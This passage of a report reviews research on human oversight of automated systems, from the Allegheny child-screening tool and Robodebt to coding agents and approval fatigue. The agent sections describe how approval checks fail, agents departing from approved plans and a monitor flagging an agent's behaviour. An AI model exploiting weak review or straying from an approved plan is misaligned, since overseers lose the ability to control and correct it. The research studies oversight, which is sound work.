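| Left after the caseworker checks only the seasonal workers | 50 | 130 |

The new software makes fewer errors, but more of them reach claimants. A notice that accuracy had risen from 80% to 85% would be true, but it would not help the caseworker find the new errors.

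*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) tested whether people notice when an AI partner becomes less accurate. In one phase, the accuracy of the AI's assessments fell from 100% to 60%. People who had information about the conditions surrounding the decision developed a better mental model of the AI's limits and were better at judging when to follow its suggestion. They did not need to see inside the AI to benefit from this information.

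### How Allegheny County scores a call

The best evidence on how operators manage with a partial understanding of their software comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone calls the county to report that a child may be suffering neglect, staff decide whether to investigate the family. (State law requires an investigation for reports of abuse, so staff have no choice about those.) Since August 2016 they have had the help of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Its first version worked in four steps:

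1. The tool collected county records on the people named in the report, such as earlier reports, criminal history, mental health treatment and public benefits.
2. For each child, one model estimated the chance of another report within two years if the county did not investigate. A second estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if it did.
3. The tool converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering a twentieth of cases.
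4. It showed the highest score from either model for any child in the report.

If one child scored 1 for another report and 15 for foster care, and a sibling scored 10 and 3, the screen showed 15. A foster care score of 18 or more made the report a "mandatory screen-in", which the county investigated unless a supervisor overrode the tool and recorded the reasons. In other cases, a call worker made a recommendation and a supervisor decided.

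The score is easy to misread. A score of 20 puts a child in the top 5% for risk, but the predicted outcome is still far from certain. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the current model predicts whether a court will remove the child from home, as Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) explain in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Removal is a reasonable stand-in for serious harm, but it also depends on what investigators and judges decide.

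### Catching wrong scores

A fault in the tool gave researchers a rare chance to see whether staff notice wrong scores in a real job. For about a year and a half, some database queries returned zero for families that did have a record, which made some scores too low or too high, though most were still close to the correct figure. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with recalculated ones, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

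The county investigated about 45% of reports in both periods, but staff changed which ones they chose. Among reports whose correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

However, staff did not simply follow the number on the screen. When the number was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of reports if it should have been higher, but about 30% if it was correct or too high. They also overrode some false alarms, investigating 66% of all reports marked as mandatory but 57% of those marked by mistake.

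A false alarm still led to an investigation more often than not. Staff were much better at spotting scores that were too low. Below the highest range, there was no comparable sign that they noticed scores that were too high.

These comparisons use the recalculated score as the standard, which is itself only a prediction. The investigators who visit families provide a better check, because they do not see the score. Among investigated reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those the tool had underestimated, but only 15% of the rest.

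Staff inattention to the tool could explain some of this pattern, since a wrong score cannot mislead someone who ignores it. The changes after August 2016 suggest that staff did pay it some attention. But *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) found that caseworkers paid attention only to very high or very low scores. In transcripts of their discussions, they explained disagreements by saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to old records and lacked context. They were unlikely to change a decision to match the score, but they showed no sign of opposing algorithms on principle.

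De-Arteaga and colleagues think Allegheny's staff caught errors because they could open the county records themselves and see the history the tool had missed. The staff had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. People who had always worked with a score might not do as well.

### What the staff knew about the tool

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call workers and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. Most knew very little about how the tool worked or what data it used, even after years of using it, and one asked the interviewer about this. By 2021, four of the nine call workers had never done the job without the tool.

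The county publishes documentation online, but it deliberately gave its staff little information. The tool's designers and administrators feared that staff who understood the model would change what they entered to get the score they wanted.

Staff experimented instead. They bet on scores before running the tool and discussed surprising results with colleagues. Some ran a report with and without a particular relative to see how the number changed. The beliefs they formed were often right, but not always:

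| What staff believed | What the tool did |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports about a family raise the score | They did |
| Younger children get higher scores | They generally did |
| The more people in a report, the higher the score | More parents, alleged perpetrators and victims raised it, but more children lowered it |
| Receiving public benefits raises the score | The tool stopped using benefit records in November 2018 |
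| The type of allegation has little or no effect | The tool had used broad types of allegation since 2018 |

A user who misunderstands how the system works can make a correction that seems sensible but is wrong. For example, a call worker who thinks a large number of children raised the score will discount the score, although the number of children lowered it.

Staff could also override the tool without knowing how the model worked, because they knew the family's circumstances. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the tool had included records about a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, separated parents had repeatedly reported each other, which raised the score without showing any new danger.

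Some disagreements arose because the tool predicted outcomes over the next two years, while many call workers were judging whether a child was safe now. A teenager who skips school may come from a family with a long record and a high score but be in no immediate danger. Calling the override a correction would be misleading in such a case, because the score and the worker's judgement could both be right.

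Staff did not always act on what they knew. An analytics team discussed overrides at monthly meetings, and some staff felt pressure not to disagree too often, so they sometimes followed a score against their own judgement. Others had stopped giving feedback because the replies only explained why the score was right. Better training in how the model works would not have solved either problem.

Call workers also had difficulty finding out when their own judgement failed. Before the tool was introduced, they did not learn what happened to the families they had passed on or turned away, except in very rare cases such as a child's death. A risk score does not provide that information either.

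### Did staff make the tool fairer?

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, found that if every child with a score of 15 or more had been investigated automatically, the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points. The gap was 9 points when staff used the tool.

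The county then pointed out problems with the data and supplied a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
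| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Cheng and colleagues' interviews suggest that staff narrowed the gap by judging each report as a whole and allowing for what they saw as the tool's limits. Staff were probably not deliberately trying to equalise the rates, because they also disagreed with the tool in ways that widened the gap.

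The county objects that it never lets the tool decide alone. Its officials called the research "hypothetical", according to Associated Press' *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, and Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison "purely theoretical". The comparison is theoretical, but it still helps show what a county would lose if it removed the staff to save money.

The choice of 15 as the cut-off is a more serious problem. Cheng and colleagues chose it partly because using the tool alone would then have led to about as many investigations as staff decisions did. In the corrected data, using the tool alone would have led to investigations of about 59% of Black and white children together, compared with about 47% under staff decisions. Part of the 17.9-point gap could therefore come from this difference in overall investigation rates. In the original data, the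 cut-off of 15 produced almost the largest gap of any cut-off between 10 and 20, although the gap was smaller for staff than for the tool at every cut-off in that range.

A smaller gap also doesn't prove that decisions were better, since the true risk may differ between the groups. In the original analysis, the tool alone was slightly more accurate than staff using the tool (51.0% against 46.5%). In the corrected data, it was slightly less accurate (48.4% against 50.4%), and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

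Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions made before and after staff began using the tool. Across 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 points, from 10.9. The overall gap widened again in later years, but the reduction lasted among children with the highest scores. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool and disclose a financial interest in a data analytics company.

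In that group, the number of children whom the county turned away and later placed in foster care fell as a share of reports, for both Black and white families. More investigations also ended without a foster placement, so some families may have gone through an unnecessary investigation. For most of these reports, the screen showed a notice instead of a score, and the default was to investigate. Staff did not need to understand the tool any better for this change to work.

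The racial gap was smaller when staff used the tool than it would have been with the tool alone. It was also smaller than when staff worked without the tool, though the size of that improvement varies a good deal between the studies.

A randomised experiment elsewhere provides some support. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills found that giving child protection workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. They suggest that a low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. Only 4% of the children in that system were Black, so the result may not apply to a county like Allegheny, where Black children feature in half of all reports.

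### Why an explanation can make people less careful

The Allegheny tool showed no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a list of its inputs might have helped staff notice the missing records. It might also have led them to think they no longer needed to open the original data, in which case they would have missed more errors.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a statistical model's help. They varied how many facts the model used and whether participants could see how it weighed them. They measured whether participants could predict the model's output, how far participants' own estimates differed from it, and whether they noticed the model's large errors.

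People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following the model when it would have helped them, and they were worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

For example, suppose the software at the benefits office refuses a claim and gives as the reason that the claimant's monthly earnings of £2,400 are above the limit of £2,000. The caseworker sees that 2,400 is more than 2,000 and confirms the refusal. But a payslip in the file shows earnings of £1,400. The explanation accurately described how the software reached a wrong answer, and the caseworker could not have found the error by checking its logic.

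Reading an explanation takes time away from reading the file, and a tidy explanation can make the software look more reliable than it is. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped people understand how the system worked but did not help them judge whether its output was correct.

The same explanation would be more useful if it directed the caseworker to outside evidence. "Earnings of £2,400, from the claim form; compare with payslip" gives the caseworker something to check in a few seconds. A figure for the software's confidence would be less helpful, because the software might calculate a 95% probability that a claimant with earnings of £2,400 does not qualify even if the £2,400 is wrong.

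Recent evidence gives some support to pairing explanations with a way to learn. In the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues described earlier, feedback on the right answers was associated with a larger improvement when the AI also gave explanations. In Tian Lu's field experiment, encouragement to question the AI helped loan officers, which is a different kind of help from a longer explanation. Another option is to ask people to decide before they see the advice.

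Expertise should help, because an experienced caseworker has more to compare an explanation with. The Allegheny staff could use county records and years of practice, while someone estimating the price of an unfamiliar apartment has little to go on beyond what is on the screen. This may be why the Allegheny staff caught many errors and the people estimating prices missed them, but the tasks were too different to test this properly. Experience does not fully protect people from automation bias, which research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues has linked to users' experience and confidence as well as to time pressure.

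### Pilots who did not know about a function

Operators may not even know that an automated system exists. Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when the one sensor it relied on indicated that the nose was pointing too steeply upwards. MCAS could do this repeatedly. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual and assumed that, if it malfunctioned, pilots would recognise the symptoms of a fault they already knew, in which the motor that adjusts the tail runs by itself, and would switch off the motor.

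In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew switched off the stabilizer motor, as Boeing had assumed pilots would, and landed safely. The next day the same thing happened to another crew in the same aircraft. They struggled with the controls but did not switch off the motor, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing then sent airlines a bulletin describing the symptoms and the procedure. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced a similar fault and switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not adjust the tail by hand. They appear to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

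The Lion Air pilots did not know that the function existed. The Ethiopian pilots had more information about how it could fail, but following the procedure left them with a problem the bulletin had not prepared them for. Regulators later required simulator training. They did not consider better knowledge alone an adequate remedy for a dangerous design, so they also required Boeing to change the software so that it compared two sensors and acted only once each time it was triggered.

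### Debts that people could not check

A person who is the subject of a decision needs a different kind of understanding from an operator. A claimant must be able to recognise an error and prove it, but does not have to know how to use the software.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made this very difficult. It compared the income people had reported with their tax records to find those the welfare agency might have overpaid. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for a longer period. If the person did not supply more detail, the system spread the total evenly across the fortnights in that period.

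Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. Averaging makes it look as if they earned A$1,000 in every fortnight in which they truthfully reported no income, so the system could produce a debt even though all the records were accurate.

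Anyone who knew about the averaging could have found this fault with a little arithmetic. But the early letters did not explain the averaging clearly, and people had to disprove the debt with payslips or bank statements that could be years old. Someone who had thrown them away, or whose employer had closed, might be unable to prove the mistake even if they understood it.

Some people appealed and won. In 2017 a tribunal member found that averaging could not establish a debt. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government did not challenge them in a higher forum, where others would have heard the argument. Robodebt, which a royal commission in 2023 called "crude and cruel", continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaged income was not lawful.

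### What the right to an explanation covers

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what an organisation must tell someone about an automated decision. In the case, C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

The court held that the GDPR entitles the person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

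Such an explanation could be very effective for the claimant with the payslip. A letter saying "We used monthly earnings of £2,400, and would have paid your claim if they had been below £2,000" shows both the wrong figure and why it matters. This kind of explanation would be less useful to the claimant with the hospital letter, because it lists only what the software used, not what it left out. That claimant would also need to know that the software never processes attachments.

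The right to an explanation is aimed at solely automated decisions. A claimant whose caseworker has reviewed the file properly may therefore have a weaker claim to an explanation of the software, even if its recommendation strongly influenced the caseworker.

Some people get no explanation. When the Associated Press reported on Allegheny County in 2022, families and their lawyers could not see the risk scores. Larimer County in Colorado was testing a similar tool and planned to share scores with families, because one of its managers thought it unethical not to. A family shown a score of 19 would at least know that the tool might have influenced the investigation, but to dispute the score they would also need to know which records had produced it.

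An appeal also requires more than understanding. Suppose half of the 200 people whom the benefits office wrongly refuses can work out what went wrong, half of those can find the document that proves it, and half of those appeal in time. Then only 25 get their money. A letter so clear that everyone understood the mistake would raise that number to 50. To help the other 150, the office would have to make evidence easier to obtain and appeals easier to file, or find the errors itself.

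Some errors can't be detected from a single file. A seasonal worker can learn why the office refused their own claim, but discovering that 150 of the 250 refusals of seasonal workers were wrong takes records of many cases and someone with the skill to analyse them. The ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* describes such an effort in Allegheny County, where the organisation obtained data and documents and examined them with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. They found that the tool could lead to unequal rates of investigation, which no family could have established from its own score.

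## How do the degrees of control work with AI agents?

An AI agent is software that works towards a goal through a series of actions, such as searching the web, running a program or editing a file. It chooses each action based on the result of the last one. The benefits office's existing software makes one recommendation per claim, but an agent may make hundreds of decisions in one task, and nobody can list them in advance.

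### Where control can attach

Suppose the benefits office asks an agent to remove duplicate records from its database of claimants. A caseworker could control the work at four points:

- At the *plan*. The agent proposes to merge any two records with the same name and date of birth. A caseworker who knows of two women called Mary Jones, born on the same day, can object before anything happens.
- At the *single action*. The agent asks for permission to delete record 4417. The caseworker can refuse, but the request doesn't show that the record belongs to the second Mary Jones.
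- At the *boundary*. The office lets the agent work only on a copy of the database, which is a limit set in advance.
- At the *result*. The caseworker compares the new database with the old one and looks for people who have disappeared.

Each point of control has a drawback. Reviewing the plan once covers every deletion, but only if the agent follows the plan. Approving 400 deletions one by one takes more than three hours if each takes 30 seconds to check. Restricting the agent to a copy takes none of the caseworker's time during the task, but the agent can still merge the wrong people within the copy. Checking the result can reveal any kind of mistake, but it comes too late if the agent has already emailed the claimants.

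Programmers have used agents more than most people have, so much of the evidence comes from them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers wrote standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions, drafted plans with the agent and reviewed the finished code. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. The researchers suggest this was because the developers split their work into small tasks that finished quickly.

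Sometimes an AI agent can act without any approval step. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined 25 applications that let agents use outside tools, including tools that can destroy data. Of the pairs of an application and a destructive tool, 60.7% did not enforce any approval by default.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by what is left for the user to do. They illustrate all five levels with the same request, from a user who wants to know how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

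| User's role | How the work gets done | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user decides what to look for. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a page or completes a line of code | Direct every step |
| Collaborator | They share a plan. The agent reads and summarises reports while the user analyses the data | Edit the plan and the agent's work, or take over |
| Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user which topics to explore and whether its sources are reliable | Comment, request changes or pause the agent, but not take over |
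| Approver | The agent picks its own sources and data. It asks for a password, or for confirmation that a bullet-pointed report will do | Name the actions that need approval beforehand, then answer requests |
| Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Read the activity log or shut the agent off |

Feng and colleagues use "operator" in a narrower sense, for the user who runs the whole task and calls on the agent for help. In the wider sense used so far, the collaborator, consultant and approver are operators too, and even the observer has an off-switch. Feng and colleagues also count another AI agent as the "user" if it made the original request.

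An agent asks a consultant an open question, such as "What do you need from this report?", but asks an approver to approve a choice it has already made, such as "I'll write it as bullet points. Is that all right?" The approver can say no, but someone who has not thought about the format will probably say yes.

Feng and colleagues argue that designers can choose the user's role separately from the agent's abilities, so the same model could fill any row of the table. They propose that an outside body test agents and certify the highest level at which each may run. But they point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs none, and they leave open how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping".

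The roles are harder to apply than the table suggests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a pilot for a survey of developers found them difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers switched to a plain five-point scale. One difficulty may be that people change roles partway through a task. A developer who rewrites the agent's plan and then spends an hour clicking "yes" has acted as both a collaborator and an approver.

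### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, also makes a coding agent called Claude Code. In early 2026 it asked by default for permission before each action, but users could turn on full auto-approval and interrupt the agent if they saw something wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users with different amounts of experience:

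| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes.

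With auto-approval, the agent acts without waiting for the user's permission, but the user can still stop it. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop checking every step and intervene when something needs redirecting. It concludes that oversight means being able to step in when it matters, and that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

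The same numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that people come to trust the agent and pay less attention. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that they "don't intervene much more often". Someone who approves each action can also stop the agent by refusing a request, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. People also interrupt for many reasons. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came from users who already had enough help to carry on alone.

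Selection also makes it harder to compare new and experienced users. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was averaging about five a day. People who had a bad experience with the agent had probably left well before reaching that number, so the experienced group would look more trusting even if nobody had come to trust the agent more. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more interruptions, and that its default settings push newcomers towards approving each step.

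Like an override rate, a count of interventions depends partly on how good the software is. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers gives some independent evidence on the two readings. If experienced users were exchanging one kind of supervision for another, developers who gave agents more freedom should have been more careful elsewhere, but Wu and colleagues found no sign of this. They compared freedom in 11 kinds of work with the approval of seven kinds of action, and in 48 of the 77 pairs, developers who gave agents more freedom also approved more actions without close review. More freedom was not associated with greater use of safeguards in any of 110 further comparisons. This favours the account based on trust, though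 not conclusively, because 57% of respondents also said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. However, the respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a year earlier hardly watched at all.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve too many requests may stop paying attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. As with the override rates discussed earlier, this figure alone can't show whether users read the requests, because most were probably for safe, routine commands that careful users would approve too.

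Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did not run the command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

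The testers were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a command deleted everything, so developers at work might do better. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but unless the vendor chose the moment of the switch at random, some of it could have occurred because people who click quickly get through more requests and so were more likely to reach the fiftieth.

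Anthropic was also studying its own product and had a reason to defend its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check. The check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, is now the default on its individual and team plans.

As with the caseworker's overrides, whether such a reviewer is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous, and a developer blocks 13.6% of those and 3% of the safe ones. (The 3% comes from everyday use, since Anthropic did not report how often its testers refused safe commands.) The developer would stop one or two dangerous commands and about 30 harmless ones. If a dangerous command would have erased a customer database, 30 needless refusals do little harm in comparison.

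Reports of real accidents show that user alertness would not always have helped. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that gaps in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the agent's request for permission told the user too little (some reports are in both groups). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever that script contains. The collection leaves out accidents that requests for permission prevented. Still, uninformative requests seem to be common. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most permission requests in current products show only the raw command on a single line.

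Wu and colleagues' respondents describe similar habits. 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%, compared with 67% for everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So a developer can read every line of code an agent writes and still approve its commands without close review. Of the respondents who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. This gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions this way.

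The survey and the accident reports make the result of Anthropic's experiment more believable, but neither repeats the experiment, so the 13.6% figure still comes from one company's study.

### Approving the plan instead

Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single requests. A plan is written in ordinary language and arrives once, when the user is still thinking about the task, so it may be a better thing to ask users to approve.

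However, the two rates are not quite comparable. Users may reject a plan only because they want a different design, but they may refuse a command to prevent damage. There are also far more commands than plans. In a task with one plan and 100 permission requests, these rates would mean an average of 0.39 rejected plans and three refused commands.

People do not always scrutinise plans. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) mention in *Waypoint* that users of another coding system, HULA, approved 82% of its plans. They also interviewed 10 software practitioners, six of whom described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or passing them through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One practitioner spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line, which is reasonable when the code is easy to undo. Another skipped a section of a plan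 and later found that reading it would have saved half an hour.

People who read an agent's plan carefully can still be misled by it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used a simulated assistant for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The researchers varied how much participants could involve themselves in planning and in carrying out the steps. Involvement helped participants repair poor plans and correct errors along the way, but in some tasks they made the plan worse. It did not help them judge when to trust the outcome, possibly because wrong plans looked plausible. Agents have improved a great deal since then and presumably produce fewer bad plans, but the remaining ones are not necessarily easier to recognise.

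The agent also has to follow the plan. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs by programming agents, which found that the agents often departed from the plans they were given. Yet several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. Suppose the caseworker spots the problem with the two Mary Joneses and tells the agent to compare addresses as well. The agent adds this to its plan, and the caseworker approves the improved version. When the agent then comes across records with no address, it goes back to matching on name and birthday, so Mary Jones still disappears.

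### Checking the result

Someone who reviews only the finished work has to find such mistakes without knowing where to look. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions had warned participants that passing these checks did not prove the code correct.

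Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), although finding a defect also creates more work.

An obvious failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the second group had only six people. If the pattern holds, users of an agent that rarely fails visibly will have few reasons to look for hidden failures.

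### Does supervising agents weaken the supervisor?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are much more pessimistic than Anthropic about the effect of experience. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the longer people supervise agents, the less able they are to do it.

Their argument begins with the developer, who has to finish a piece of work and also supervise the agent doing it. Every minute of supervision delays the work. The agent produces plans, logs and requests faster than anyone can read them, which leads to approval fatigue. Over time, people who no longer do the work themselves also lose the skill they would need to recognise a mistake, as Bainbridge argued about earlier forms of automation.

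AI agents pose a danger that older machines did not. Developers of AI systems often treat users' approval as a sign of success and may use it in training. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make it easier to approve without thinking, so the next round of training relies on even less reliable approvals.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent needs authorisation for actions already under way. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Against the claim that better-aligned AI will make supervision unnecessary, they argue that nobody has yet demonstrated this and that the human ratings used to align AI come from the same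 tired people. They partly accept the objection that better tools would help, but also want employers to change how they organise the work.

Some parts of this argument have more support than others. Anthropic's experiment and Wu and colleagues' survey are both consistent with the claim about fatigue. The claim about lost skill relies more on self-reports and research into other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The training loop is plausible, but the paper describes it as a potential mechanism.

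*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how the same people's reviewing changes over months. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's record, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From the first tenth of people's reviews to the last, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

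Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, since people who approved more also commented less. That is suggestive, but good code also needs fewer comments. The agents received updates during those months, and the researchers did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also examined 400 repeat reviewers and found nearly the same rise, from an average of 30.5% to 36.6%. But it found no decline on four measures of the language in the comments, so reviewers seem to have written fewer comments without putting less into each one.

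Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle whether practice with AI agents makes people better or worse supervisors either. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference. With 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Researchers would also need different evidence for fatigue and for loss of skill. If testers block fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests, a break may be enough to restore their attention. Mitchell and colleagues' stronger claim is about people who can't see what is wrong even when rested. To test it, researchers would have to give the same developers the same kind of planted command at the start of a working day, and again after six months of working with agents.

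## Which arrangements make human review work better?

A remedy has to address the reason review is failing. A break may restore a tired reviewer's attention, but it can't help a caseworker who never receives the claimant's payslip. Gaube and colleagues set out five conditions for effective oversight, three for noticing a problem and two for acting on it. The table applies them to the benefits office and adds possible remedies for each.

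| Condition | How it can fail in the benefits office | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The right information is available | Nobody checks the 9,000 payments, so nobody knows how many are wrong | Sample unseen cases, look for patterns, tell claimants what the caseworker read |
| The reviewer notices it | The caseworker has already seen "refuse" and doesn't open the payslip | Decide before seeing the recommendation, spend more time on doubtful cases |
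| The reviewer interprets it correctly | The caseworker reads a risk score of 90 as a 90% chance | Plant errors and discuss the results |
| The reviewer is able and willing to act | The caseworker expects a manager to question every override | Audit agreement as well as disagreement |
| A workable way to intervene exists | Rejecting a recommendation takes four extra minutes | Make disagreement as easy as agreement |

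Human review works better when people act on problems quickly as well as notice them quickly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on how AI developers supervise their own agents, describes an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the run.

Gaube and colleagues tried out a template based on their framework in four areas, including hiring and air traffic control. They found weaknesses in the planned oversight but did not measure whether organisations that meet the framework's conditions make fewer errors.

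### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

A caseworker who sees the software's recommendation to refuse before reading the file may read it looking for reasons to refuse. Having to record a decision first gives the caseworker an independent view to compare with the software's. Researchers use the term *cognitive forcing* for designs like this that interrupt automatic acceptance.

Earlier results were encouraging. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in tasks with single, separate decisions. In the legal experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people judged cases using testimonies. When the AI was wrong, those who judged before seeing its assessment were more accurate than those who saw it first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that even physicians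 deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view.

The legal result confirms only that a wrong recommendation misleads people, because it compares judgements some people made before seeing the AI's recommendation with judgements others made afterwards. It doesn't show whether people keep a correct first judgement once they see that the software disagrees, which an office also needs to know.

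In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with an AI that got steadily worse. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before answering. The other half answered first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. The researchers told everyone the AI was 96% accurate, but they had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten sounds, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

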